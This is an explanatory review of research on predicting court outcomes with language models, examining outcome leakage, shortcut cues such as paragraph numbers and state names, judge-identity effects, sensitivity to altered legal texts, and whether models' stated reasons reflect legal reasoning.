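Removing every phrase that reveals the verdict would still leave the court's selection of facts. The tribunal's sentence about the machine guard contains no such phrase. Deleting "first mentioned" would leave the dates of the report and the dismissal, which decide the claim. The summaries add a second round of selection, because a language model wrote them from judgments that already stated the result.

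A model can thus score about 62 on these summaries without the most obvious clues to the outcome. It might score much lower on the forms that claimants and employers file, but researchers can't find out until they get access to them. In Strasbourg, where researchers had the earlier text, scores fell sharply in four of the five years.

### Predicting the facts from the evidence

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to replace the court's facts with predicted ones. Before a trial, the parties usually know the plaintiff's claims and what evidence they have, but not which facts the judge will accept. One system therefore predicts the facts from the claims and a list of the evidence, and a second predicts the judgment from the claims and the predicted facts. In the experiments, the second system also received the original evidence.

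Their dataset, LFPBench, contains 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types. In one, a landlord demanded about 142,000 yuan from a restaurant, partly for unpaid rent, and submitted evidence that the tenant had not moved out by 7 July 2023. The tenant submitted a closure request and a chat record to show that it had left on 31 May. The judge accepted the landlord's account of the date, found that the tenant owed rent for June, and awarded about 36,000 yuan. A system that predicts the facts has to weigh these documents against each other, because a summary of the evidence would only repeat the contradiction.

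The models had to predict whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected each claim. Always choosing "fully supported", the most common label, would be right for 38.7% of the claims. The table shows the accuracy of four general-purpose language models from 2024 with three kinds of input.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Facts found by the court |
|---|---|---|---|
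| GPT-4o | 50.67 | 51.47 | 55.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80 | 52.58 | 56.44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.09 | 48.10 | 49.45 |
| Llama 3.1 Chinese 8B | 40.31 | 40.49 | 40.18 |
| Average | 46.72 | 48.16 | 50.46 |

Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts first closes 38.5% of the gap between models' scores with evidence alone and with the facts found by the court. That is correct for the averages, but it is a gain of only 1.44 points on a gap of 3.74. Qwen accounts for more than half of the gain. For GPT-4o, predicted facts closed only about 16% of the gap. Two small models specialised in law averaged 33.16% with evidence alone, about the same as random guessing among three labels, and did worse with predicted facts.

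The extra step also helped least when both sides had submitted evidence, which is when the facts are most likely to be in dispute. In those cases, predicted facts raised the average accuracy of the general models only from 43.55% to 44.11%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.91% to 49.39%. When the defendant had submitted no evidence, the average rose from 51.60% to 54.40%.

The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. In a test on cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 18.4% of cases when the defendant's evidence came last, but in only 1.8% when the plaintiff's came last. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.2% of cases. The models also tended to predict complete wins too often for plaintiffs who had submitted many more items than the defendant, although more items do not necessarily make a stronger case.

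The gap of 3.74 points between evidence and court-found facts is much smaller than the 28-point gap in the Strasbourg comparison for 2019. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues only prompted their models, while the Strasbourg models were trained on facts sections and could learn the wording that goes with each outcome.

The evidence lists also contain some leakage, because GPT-4o extracted them from the finished judgments. A judge may describe the document that decided the case in detail and mention the others only briefly. But the lists omit much of what the original documents contained, which makes the task harder than it would be for a lawyer with the full file. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller with the parties' own documents.

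## Which words and facts move a prediction

A model can predict the right outcome for the wrong reason even if its input contains no leakage. Suppose a prisoner complains to the European Court of Human Rights that guards beat him, and the evidence includes a medical report. The beating and the report are legally relevant because the Court can rely on them to find inhuman treatment. The name of the state also helps predict the outcome, since the Court has found far more violations against some states than others, but it is not a legal ground for finding a violation. The text also contains brackets, commas and the word "the", which have no bearing on the case but may be more common in cases with a particular outcome.

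The state's name and the bracket are both shortcuts. The state's name may remain a useful predictor for years, but a bracket can become useless as soon as a different clerk drafts the facts.

### Brackets and the word "the"

Researchers can find out which words affect a prediction by hiding each word in turn and measuring how much the model's score for the correct label falls. If the score is 0.80 with the full text and 0.55 without "bruises", that word has an importance of 0.25. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Legal-BERT on the Strasbourg cases in LexGLUE.

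In one case, Legal-BERT predicted no violation. Removing one opening bracket from the text made it predict violations of five articles, which protect liberty, religion, expression, assembly and freedom from discrimination. In another case, it predicted a violation of the prohibition of torture, and removing one "the" made it also predict a violation of the right to liberty.

It is less clear how often this happens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected the most important 5% of words and found mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". These are the most common items in any English text, so a random 5% would look much the same. They also found that words were about as frequent among the important 5% as in the training cases, which random selection would also produce.

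In their other, more informative test, they hid single words or punctuation marks and counted how often the set of predicted articles changed. On violated articles, hiding a punctuation mark changed 0.18% of Legal-BERT's predictions, and hiding a function word changed 0.22%. For Longformer, both rates were about 8.5%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also write that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments. This figure could be consistent with Legal-BERT's much lower rates above if it counts every case in which at least one of hundreds of possible edits changes the judgment, but they don't explain the difference.

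On LEDGAR, hiding a single word changed 11.27% of Legal-BERT's predictions. This sensitivity is not always a fault, since a lawyer might also struggle to label a short contract clause without its key term.

#### Two attempted remedies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer Legal-BERT towards content. They used software that extracts short statements of who did what to whom, such as "officers – beat – applicant", and merges different mentions of the same person. One method, CIESAM, feeds these statements to the model together with the original text. The other, CASAM, changes the attention score between each pair of words:

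new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × old score × A

A is 1 if the extracted statements link the two words and 0 if they don't. With α at 0.5, a score of 4 stays at 4 for a linked pair but drops to 2 for an unlinked pair, which reduces the unlinked pair's influence. As a side effect, the formula also moves the negative scores of unlinked pairs towards zero, which gives those pairs more influence.

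Chen, Zhang and colleagues' own run of Legal-BERT scored 72.3 micro-F1 on violated articles, compared with 73.4 for CIESAM and 73.8 for CASAM. They report gains of 3.4 and 3.8 points, but these are measured from LexGLUE's published score of 70.0 for Legal-BERT, so most of the reported gain doesn't come from the new methods. The remaining 1.1 to 1.5 points are not much more than the variation between training runs in LexGLUE. The share of predictions that changed when a function word was hidden fell from 0.22% to 0.11% with CASAM but rose to 0.31% with CIESAM.

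Neither method can tell which content matters in law. "The applicant was born in 1970" is also a statement that the software could extract.

### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found much stronger shortcuts in the 2019 Strasbourg dataset on which HIER-BERT scored 82.0. About 2,600 of its roughly 7,000 training cases are complaints that the Court declared inadmissible, which the dataset labels as non-violations.

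In a judgment, a section on procedure comes before the facts and names the applicant's lawyer. Decisions on inadmissible complaints have no such section, so their facts open with a standard sentence about who represented the applicant, and their paragraph numbers start lower. A model can recognise many "non-violations" from the word "represented" or a low paragraph number, without using anything that happened to the applicant.

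Santosh and colleagues trained a hierarchical model on this dataset, and it reached a macro-F1 of 81.23. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.16, close to chance. The unfamiliar format may explain part of this drop. But a model they trained without the numbers scored 82.67, so the first model had relied heavily on a cue that was unnecessary for the task. They also found that adding the word "represented" to a case with a violation could flip the prediction.

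These results make it more plausible that other high scores on Strasbourg facts sections came partly from recognising the document type. LexGLUE's version avoids this problem because it contains only admissible cases.

In their 2019 comparison of neural models, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras used software to replace the names of people, places and other entities with general tags, such as "person". Models that they trained and tested on the masked cases scored only slightly lower, which shows that a model can predict almost as well without names. As with the paragraph numbers, however, a model trained on the full text may still rely on names even if it doesn't need them. A more direct test would swap the names in the test cases and count how many predictions change.

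### Training a model to ignore shortcuts

Santosh and colleagues wanted to remove such cues without asking lawyers to annotate thousands of cases. They trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from the presence of a few words, and listed the words the trees used. They then deleted those words from the data and trained new trees, repeating this to find more. A co-author who specialises in the Strasbourg court went through the list and marked the words with no legal relevance.

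The next step was adversarial training. The main model turns a case into a vector and predicts the outcome from it. Additional small networks try to work out from the same vector which state the case is against, how long the text is and which of the irrelevant words it contains. Training improves these small networks but adjusts the main model in the opposite direction, so that their guesses get worse:

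loss of the main model = error on the outcome − λ × errors of the small networks

The weight λ sets how strongly the main model avoids the unwanted information. If the method works, the vector still helps predict the outcome but no longer reveals the state or the length.

To compare the models with experts, Santosh and colleagues computed how much each paragraph contributed to a prediction. If an expert had marked six paragraphs as relevant, the researchers took the model's top six and counted how many the expert had also marked. The table shows this agreement in percent, on 50 test cases for each set of expert markings, and the macro-F1 on the full test sets.

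| Task | Agreement: random paragraphs | Agreement: ordinary model | Agreement: all cues removed | Macro-F1: ordinary model | Macro-F1: all cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Articles allegedly violated | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Articles violated, given the claims | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

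Agreement rose by 3.6 to 5.9 points. Accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, and two of the four scores improved slightly. A rise in agreement of this size matters because the ordinary model had barely beaten a random choice of paragraphs, although the standard errors are about three points.

More than half of the paragraphs that contributed most to the predictions were still ones the expert had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model had come to rely on other shortcuts, which may be harder to spot. Nobody had measured how often two experts would choose the same paragraphs, so the highest realistic score is unknown. Agreement with the expert on paragraphs also doesn't show that a model applies the law to them correctly.

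### Good predictors that are not reasons

There is reason to remove the state from the model's vector even if it helps to predict outcomes. A cue can predict an outcome because it tends to accompany a legal ground. If a state has badly overcrowded prisons, it will lose many cases about prison conditions, and its name will predict violations, but the Court finds those violations because of the conditions. A model that uses the name will be wrong about a prisoner from that state who has a decent cell.

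The judge's identity is a harder case because the judge may influence the outcome. French law lists factors that a judge may consider when deciding where a child will live after the parents separate, such as the child's wishes and earlier arrangements, but it does not say how to weigh them, so two judges can weigh the same facts differently. A lawyer may correctly expect a particular judge to favour the mother, but neither the lawyer nor the judge can cite that as a reason for the decision.

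*The Judge Variable* tests how much the judge's identity helps to predict such rulings. It uses 18,937 rulings on individual children from 10,306 French appeal cases. About 67% of the children were to live with their mother, 22% with their father and 10% with both. A language model extracted the facts from each judgment as fixed categories, such as what each parent requested and whether a parent had a history of abuse. The study trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the rulings of the remaining judges. It replaced the judges' names with code words because French law forbids profiling judges.

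#### Is the comparison fair?

The study's headline result is an F1 of 92.85 for the best single-judge model, compared with 82.63 for the general model. The higher score is the best of 78 results, from 13 judges, three algorithms and two ways of balancing the training data. That model got three of its 63 test rulings wrong. With the other balancing method, the same algorithm got six wrong, and its F1 fell to 86.54. The general model was tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges, so the two scores are for different cases.

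The study also makes a better comparison by having both types of model predict the same judge's rulings. With a random forest, one of the algorithms used, the judge's own model beat the general model for all 13 judges, by 0.2 to 14.6 points. The average lead was 5.3 points, about half the study's headline gap.

Even this lead may have causes other than the judge. Many cases involve siblings, who usually get the same ruling. The test sets contain a fifth of each judge's rulings, and if the split separated siblings, a judge's own model could have been trained on one sibling's case and tested on another's. The general model could not have had this advantage because its training data included none of these judges' cases. Eleven of the 13 judges also sat in only one city, so their models may have learned the practice of the local court. A general model trained on other judges from the same court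 would be a fairer comparison.

The extracted facts are another possible cause. They include whether each parent is fit to care for the child, and they come from the finished judgment, so a model of one judge could partly learn how that judge describes the winning parent.

If the models had captured something unique to each judge, the model trained on a judge's own data should usually predict that judge best. But for seven of the 13 judges, at least one model trained on another judge's data did better. On the 72 test rulings of a judge in Saint-Denis, Réunion, the judge's own model scored 84.68, while the model of a judge in Besançon scored 92.14. With 12 other models to compare and small test sets, chance will produce some results like this. The study provides reasonable evidence that data from the same judge or court help prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from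 the judge.

*The Judge Variable* also cites a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, who predicted Strasbourg outcomes with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. These names, too, may be proxies. They help to reveal which state the case is against, because the judge elected for that state normally sits in the Chamber.

### Changing a case and comparing the answers

Large language models accept any text, so they are easy to test with two versions of a case. Under Chinese law, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine normally carries up to three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. Changing 2 grams to 20 should therefore change the predicted sentence, but changing the buyer's gender should not. A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that always gave the same answer would pass the gender test but fail the quantity test.

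In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases, averaging 135 characters. For each pair, they recorded whether the edits change the set of applicable statutes. For example, if an edit adds that the defendant surrendered to the police, the article on voluntary surrender should appear in the answer.

LexGuard adds several steps to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One agent looks for facts and statutes that support the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet the conditions of each statute. LexGuard's developers compared it with GPT-5.2 alone. After edits that should change the answer, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right statutes in 69.1% of cases and LexGuard in 77.0%. The gap was much larger when the test required a choice among easily confused statutes, with GPT-5.2 at 58.6% and LexGuard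 at 88.7%.

These scores measure whether the model answers the edited case correctly. It may have given the same answer to the original case, where it was wrong, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model responded to the edit. Some pairs also combine several edits. One adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to a bribery case, so any of them could explain a changed answer. A breakdown by type of edit covers only 296 cases, and it is unclear whether the main comparison uses more. The published scores for changes that should not matter come from tests in which researchers deliberately added misleading text, so they provide little evidence about the effect of harmless differences in wording.

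#### Irrelevant detail in a question

Legally irrelevant differences in a text matter most for people without a lawyer, who may not know which parts of their story are relevant. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already tidied up. They added noise to 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. Some versions had a typing error in every fourth, third or second word. Others had 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or two such sentences between every sentence and answer option.

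Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, were generally less accurate on messy questions than on tidy ones, and the best model on tidy questions was not always the best on messy ones. More typing errors did not always lower accuracy further. Each score is based on 100 questions, so its margin of error is up to about 10 points either way. Lou and Shin also removed all line breaks from the versions with scenery, so the missing layout may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

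The edits are not very realistic either. Few people misspell every second word, and a tenant asking about an eviction is more likely to mention that the landlord was rude than to describe a lake. Lou and Shin expect details like the landlord's rudeness to harm predictions more than scenery does, because they are harder to distinguish from the relevant facts, but they did not test this. The three models were also already old and small by 2026.

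#### Altered legal texts

Changing the law in the input can also change a prediction. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents altered to imply a wrong answer without stating it. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relationship between the acts. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material.

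| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so three of these models did worse than chance with the altered documents. Gemini must have changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one on at least 56% of the questions. The models that scored highest with the correct documents tended to score lowest with the altered ones, perhaps because they follow any document more closely.

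Molfetta and colleagues regard this as excessive trust in authority, but it is partly the behaviour that should score well on a paired test. If a regulation's date changes, a careful reader's answer should change too, and a convincing forgery might also mislead a lawyer. The models' answers without documents show only that the models had learned something that conflicted with the altered text, not that they could have identified which of the two was wrong.

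Molfetta and colleagues also ran the same test on medical exam questions and conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine. Their results support this for GPT-OSS 120B, which still scored 54.8% with altered medical texts. But four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. Llama, for example, scored only 11.9% with the altered medical texts.

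Even a small amount of wrong material greatly reduced accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of the model in the table, answered 88.4% of the legal questions correctly when given the correct documents and 53.9% when given none. When Molfetta and colleagues altered a fifth of the passages, its accuracy fell to 35.7%, lower than with no documents.

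## Whether the models follow legal reasoning

A model can rely on the relevant facts of a case without applying the law to them. For the banned book on the Basque Country, applying the law means applying Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression but allows some restrictions. The Strasbourg court asks whether the state interfered with this freedom, whether a law authorised the interference, whether it served a legitimate aim such as preventing disorder, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last three questions define the exception to the freedom. To answer them, the judges match the facts to each condition and compare the ban with earlier cases, which they either follow or distinguish.

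Judges also publish their reasons. If they hold that a ban was unnecessary because the book had caused no unrest, a government defending a ban in a later case can argue that there was unrest. If a model outputs only a label, the government has no reasoning to dispute.

Predicting the outcome correctly doesn't require working through the four questions. In the freedom-of-expression cases that Raina and colleagues used, always answering "violation" was about as accurate as GPT-5.4. A good lawyer may also work through all four questions and still predict the wrong outcome, because people can reasonably disagree about what is "necessary".

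### Networks tested on a known rule

Nobody can write down the complete rule that a real court follows, so it is hard to check whether a network has learned it. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a rule. A pensioner receives a benefit for visiting a relative in hospital if six conditions hold:

- The pensioner has reached pension age, 60 for women and 65 for men.
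- They have paid four of the last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. Each case had 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Three small networks then classified 98.75 to 99.25% of new cases correctly.

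Bench-Capon next varied only the age and sex of people who met all the other conditions. Two of the networks accepted almost everyone, even small children. The third used age but set the limits far too low, with a gap of 15 years between the limits for men and women instead of five. All three treated the distance condition as always satisfied.

The networks could still be right 99% of the time if they checked only four of the six conditions. Among 1,200 ineligible people, 200 are designed to fail each condition. Their other facts are random, so this calculation assumes that they also fail each of the other conditions half the time. A network that checks only four conditions correctly rejects the 800 people designed to fail one of those. Of the other 400, half also fail the first of the four conditions, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, which leaves 25 people wrongly accepted. If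 the network also accepts all 1,200 eligible people, it is right in 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or 99%.

The networks were much less accurate, at 72 to 77%, when each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 83% if half the people were eligible, so these networks had probably learned some of those four only loosely.

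In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. The table shows the accuracy of their simplest network. In the last two columns, only the named condition determines whether a person is eligible.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One failed condition | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
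| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 with one failed condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The three versions scored almost the same on the ordinary test, although the first had learned almost nothing about two of the conditions. Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. Training on near misses helped far more, but constructing near misses requires already knowing the conditions.

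Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, the duty to repair damage under Dutch tort law. They described each case by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. One condition of the duty is that the wrongful act can be attributed to the person, for example because they were at fault. Networks trained on about a third of the possible cases scored 98 to 99% on the general test. In a test of this one condition, they scored 91 to 94%, but always finding the person liable would have scored 87.5%.

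Steging and colleagues report that the most complex network wrongly predicted liability in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not attributable. This figure is hard to reconcile with the network's overall accuracy on the same test, which implies an error rate of roughly half to three-quarters in those cases. By either estimate, a network with high general accuracy often predicted liability for acts that the law does not attribute to the person.

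These experiments used tidy tables of facts instead of text, so they don't measure how often text models miss a condition. They do show that a model can score high on ordinary cases and still miss one. Bench-Capon thought real claims might contain more near misses than the first training set, since people with no chance of a benefit rarely apply, but considered the argument inconclusive.

The 2019 Strasbourg dataset contained few near misses. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found that only 652 of the dataset's 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were correctly labelled. Most of the others were inadmissible complaints that a model can recognise from their format.

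### Which earlier cases a model relies on

Lawyers often argue from precedent, so another way to examine a model's reasoning is to study how it uses earlier cases. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell treated the training cases as the model's possible precedents. Measuring a case's influence directly would mean removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the error on a new case changes. This would take about 8,000 training runs, one for each training case.

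They used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving a training case slightly more weight:

influence of case z on new case z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss on a case, and ∇ℓ describes how that loss changes as each of the model's weights changes. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. The result is negative if fitting z moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on z′.

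Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with the precedents relevant to each Strasbourg judgment. They called a precedent "applied" if its outcome matched that of the new case and "distinguished" if it differed. They defined relevant precedents narrowly as the cases the judges cited, and broadly as all earlier cases in which the applicants had invoked the same articles.

The rank correlations between the four models' precedents and the judges' were between 0.084 and 0.157 overall, and between 0.138 and 0.183 for correctly predicted cases, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The model with the highest F1, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest F1, 0.64, had 0.137. Choosing a model by its F1 would therefore have missed the one whose precedents were closest to the judges'.

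Even the highest correlations may overstate how closely the models follow precedent. They come from applied precedents under the broad definition, which includes every successful earlier claim under the same articles. A classifier learns most from examples with the same label, so it could produce such a correlation without following precedent. For distinguished precedents, the correlations ranged from −0.026 to 0.020. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers are poor at recognising claims that judges will reject.

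For the cases judges cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. This is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because judges cite very few cases. The data contain 2,012 applied precedents, the most common type of citation, among roughly 700,000 or more pairs of an earlier and a new case. If the correlation covers all these pairs, even a model that ranked every cited case above all the others would reach only about 0.09.

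Wrong predictions don't seem to explain the weak results either. When Valvoda and Cotterell chose precedents to fit the outcome the model had predicted, the overall correlations fell to 0.032 or less, so the models were not simply following a different but consistent line of cases. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, adds that the study uses facts written after the decision, so it can't explain a real forecast.

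### Do models and experts choose the same passages?

Most attempts to explain these models compare the passages in a case's facts that drive a prediction with those an expert has marked, as Santosh and colleagues did when they removed shortcuts. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) introduced an earlier dataset with rationales for 50 cases, all by one legal expert, so it can't show how far experts agree.

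In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcomes of the same 40 Strasbourg cases and mark their reasons word by word, separately for each article. The specialists knew which articles the applicants had invoked but not the outcomes. Researchers had often told experts the outcome beforehand, which can lead them to look for passages that justify it.

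Agreement between the two experts was weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.24 over 76 combinations of a case and an article, and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.56. One expert marked 485 words on average and the other 373, out of about 2,800 in a case.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to missing information about the complaint. Article 6, for example, contains several rights, and an expert who knows only that the applicant invoked it has to guess which one is at issue. In about a quarter of the 50 cases they sampled, the court's database did not list all the articles invoked. Some disagreement is also normal in law, since the Convention's abstract terms allow more than one sound argument.

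The tested models agreed little with either expert on which passages mattered, and models that predicted outcomes better did not agree noticeably more. But the experts disagreed with each other so much that a model could choose defensible passages and still score badly. A better test is to ask a lawyer whether the model's passages support the outcome.

Namazov and colleagues used two methods to extract the passages that mattered most to the predictions of a hierarchical version of Legal-BERT. They tested the methods by giving the model only the extracted passages, which should leave its confidence almost unchanged, and then the text without them, which should lower it. Both methods did well on these tests.

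One legal expert marked the passages that supported the court's finding of a violation in ten cases. A second expert then judged these passages and those chosen by the two methods. The model's "reasons" differed substantially from those of the legal experts.

These results suggest that the problem lies in the classifier rather than the extraction methods. If the extracted passages drive its predictions, but a lawyer would not accept them as grounds for a violation, the classifier is relying on something other than legal grounds. Ten cases under two articles are too few to show how common this is.

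### Reasons written by language models

Large language models can produce a full legal argument along with a verdict, but even a legally sound argument might not describe how the model reached that verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. By this definition, a faithful explanation can still be legally wrong.

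Outsiders can't see the full reasoning process of commercial models. In the study by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged between 1,700 and 3,550 hidden reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI charges for these tokens but returns at most a short summary of them.

The reasons human judges give are not always reliable either. *Judge AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which three of 31 judges gave reasons that did not match their decision.

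#### When the legal question changes

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case the same and changed the law. They asked open models with 8 to 70 billion weights whether the facts showed a violation of Article 8, on private life, and then of Article 3, on inhuman treatment. The models had to name the law they relied on. Across four legal tasks, they named the right law in 67 to 100% of their answers, but this was easy because the question usually contained it.

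The models answered questions about two different articles in each of 30 Strasbourg cases. Where they gave a clear answer to both questions, they changed their verdict in 31 to 59% of cases. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the state may have violated neither article. Some changes were noise, because rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23% of the verdicts.

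A cleaner test used confidentiality agreements. In 12 of the 30 cases, the right answer was "yes" for one contractual obligation and "no" for the other, so a model that applied the clauses correctly would give different answers for the two. The six models tested did so in only 6 to 8 of those cases.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. That is right, but the contract test doesn't show that the models' answers were unaffected by the clauses. A model unaffected by them would never change its answer, and one that answered at random would change it in about six of the 12 cases. The best model was right about 77% of the time on the full sample. If its errors on the two questions were independent, it would change its answer in about 64% of cases, or roughly eight of the 12, so ordinary mistakes could explain the result.

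They also replaced the name of a cited case in CaseHOLD with "Doe v. Roe", which changed at most 22% of the answers. This is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the right answer stays the same and the surrounding text may be enough to find it.

#### Right outcome, wrong law

Researchers can also test whether a model's verdicts depend on the law by giving it the correct law. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, asked models to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases, with and without the statutes the court had applied.

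When the prompt included the statutes, DeepSeek V3's average error fell from 19.6 to 14.9 months. But the error of DISC-LawLLM, a model specialised in Chinese law, rose from 32.0 to 46.2 months, and that of LexiLaw, another legal model, from 24.5 to 29.0. If these two models had derived the sentence from the statute, the right statute should have reduced their error. They may have relied on typical sentences for similar facts, or the longer prompt may have made their predictions worse.

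DeepSeek's errors were relatively small, but only 64% of its predictions passed a logical check and stayed within the range allowed by the statutes it had chosen. The small Taiwanese model predicted prison terms well but named few of the right provisions.

#### The right steps, done thinly

GPT-5.4 usually follows the structure of an Article 10 argument. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students compare its assessments with the court's own. There were four expected steps in each assessment, and the model included 96% of them even without instructions on how to reason. The students rated the thoroughness of the steps at 3.95 out of 5 on average, and at 4.45 when the prompt set out the test in detail. However, the model got one fewer case right with the detailed prompt.

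In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference is enough to establish a violation, but the model went on to the next steps and did not predict a violation on that ground. It had also relied on a Turkish court's ruling that the Constitutional Court later overturned.

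In the last step, the model missed the practical point that decided the case. Outsiders can hide messages in a thick stack of photocopies more easily than in a published book, and prison staff can't be expected to read every page. The Strasbourg court therefore accepted the restriction. The court also relied on the parties not having disputed the restriction's lawfulness, which the model could not have known from its input.

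Across 60 rated assessments, thoroughness was almost uncorrelated with whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08). The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning. The data are consistent with that view, but even a strong relationship would have been very hard to detect because most ratings were 4 or 5, the students' agreement on exact scores was barely above chance, and the assessments covered only 22 cases.

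Using language models as graders doesn't solve this problem. Three leading models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

Good style makes legal texts written by models harder to assess. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes language models taking the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes. None of them wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. But the models scored very well on style, and their judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners.

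*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones on key dimensions, and found those by Claude 3 hard to tell from human ones. The tasks and graders differed, so both results may be correct. But the Polish examiners' first impression is a reason to be careful with ratings made without checking each provision.

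### Is a forecast useful without legal reasons?

Bex and Prakken argued in 2021 that judges learn nothing useful from a predicted outcome. Prakken (2024) summarises the argument in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* Judges make decisions rather than predict them, and they have to justify those decisions on legal grounds, which don't include statistical correlations.

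Prakken also rejects the idea that a judge who departs from an accurate model's prediction should have to explain why. If a model is right in 85% of test cases and predicts that the plaintiff will win, that does not mean this plaintiff has an 85% chance of winning. Prakken compares this to knowing that 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week. That figure can't be used to judge how likely Claudia, an Italian with a pasta allergy, is to eat pasta. Similarly, a judge always knows more about the case than the model's accuracy rate takes into account.

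The argument is convincing for a judge who has read the whole file, but weaker for someone who knows less. Until people learn of Claudia's allergy, 98% is a sensible estimate. A worker deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit may be in a similar position. Prakken accepts that predictions might help litigants if researchers can describe an area of law by stable features, have enough data, and build a system that can discuss the case with the user.

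Medvedeva and McBride consider legal explanations essential if a system replaces a judge or advises people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of the result. They call explanations "desirable but not essential" for lawyers who use the system as an additional tool, since lawyers should explain the likely outcome themselves. In 2023 they knew of no system whose explanations were grounded in law, concerned future judgments and had passed a suitable test of their soundness.

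Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do, which supports the view that a model can be useful without following legal reasoning. He was describing the work of lawyers, whose clients want to know what will happen to them. A company deciding whether to accept a settlement can use an accurate forecast even if nobody can explain it, just as an insurer can use accident rates. This view works less well for judges, who can't decide a case by predicting how they will rule.

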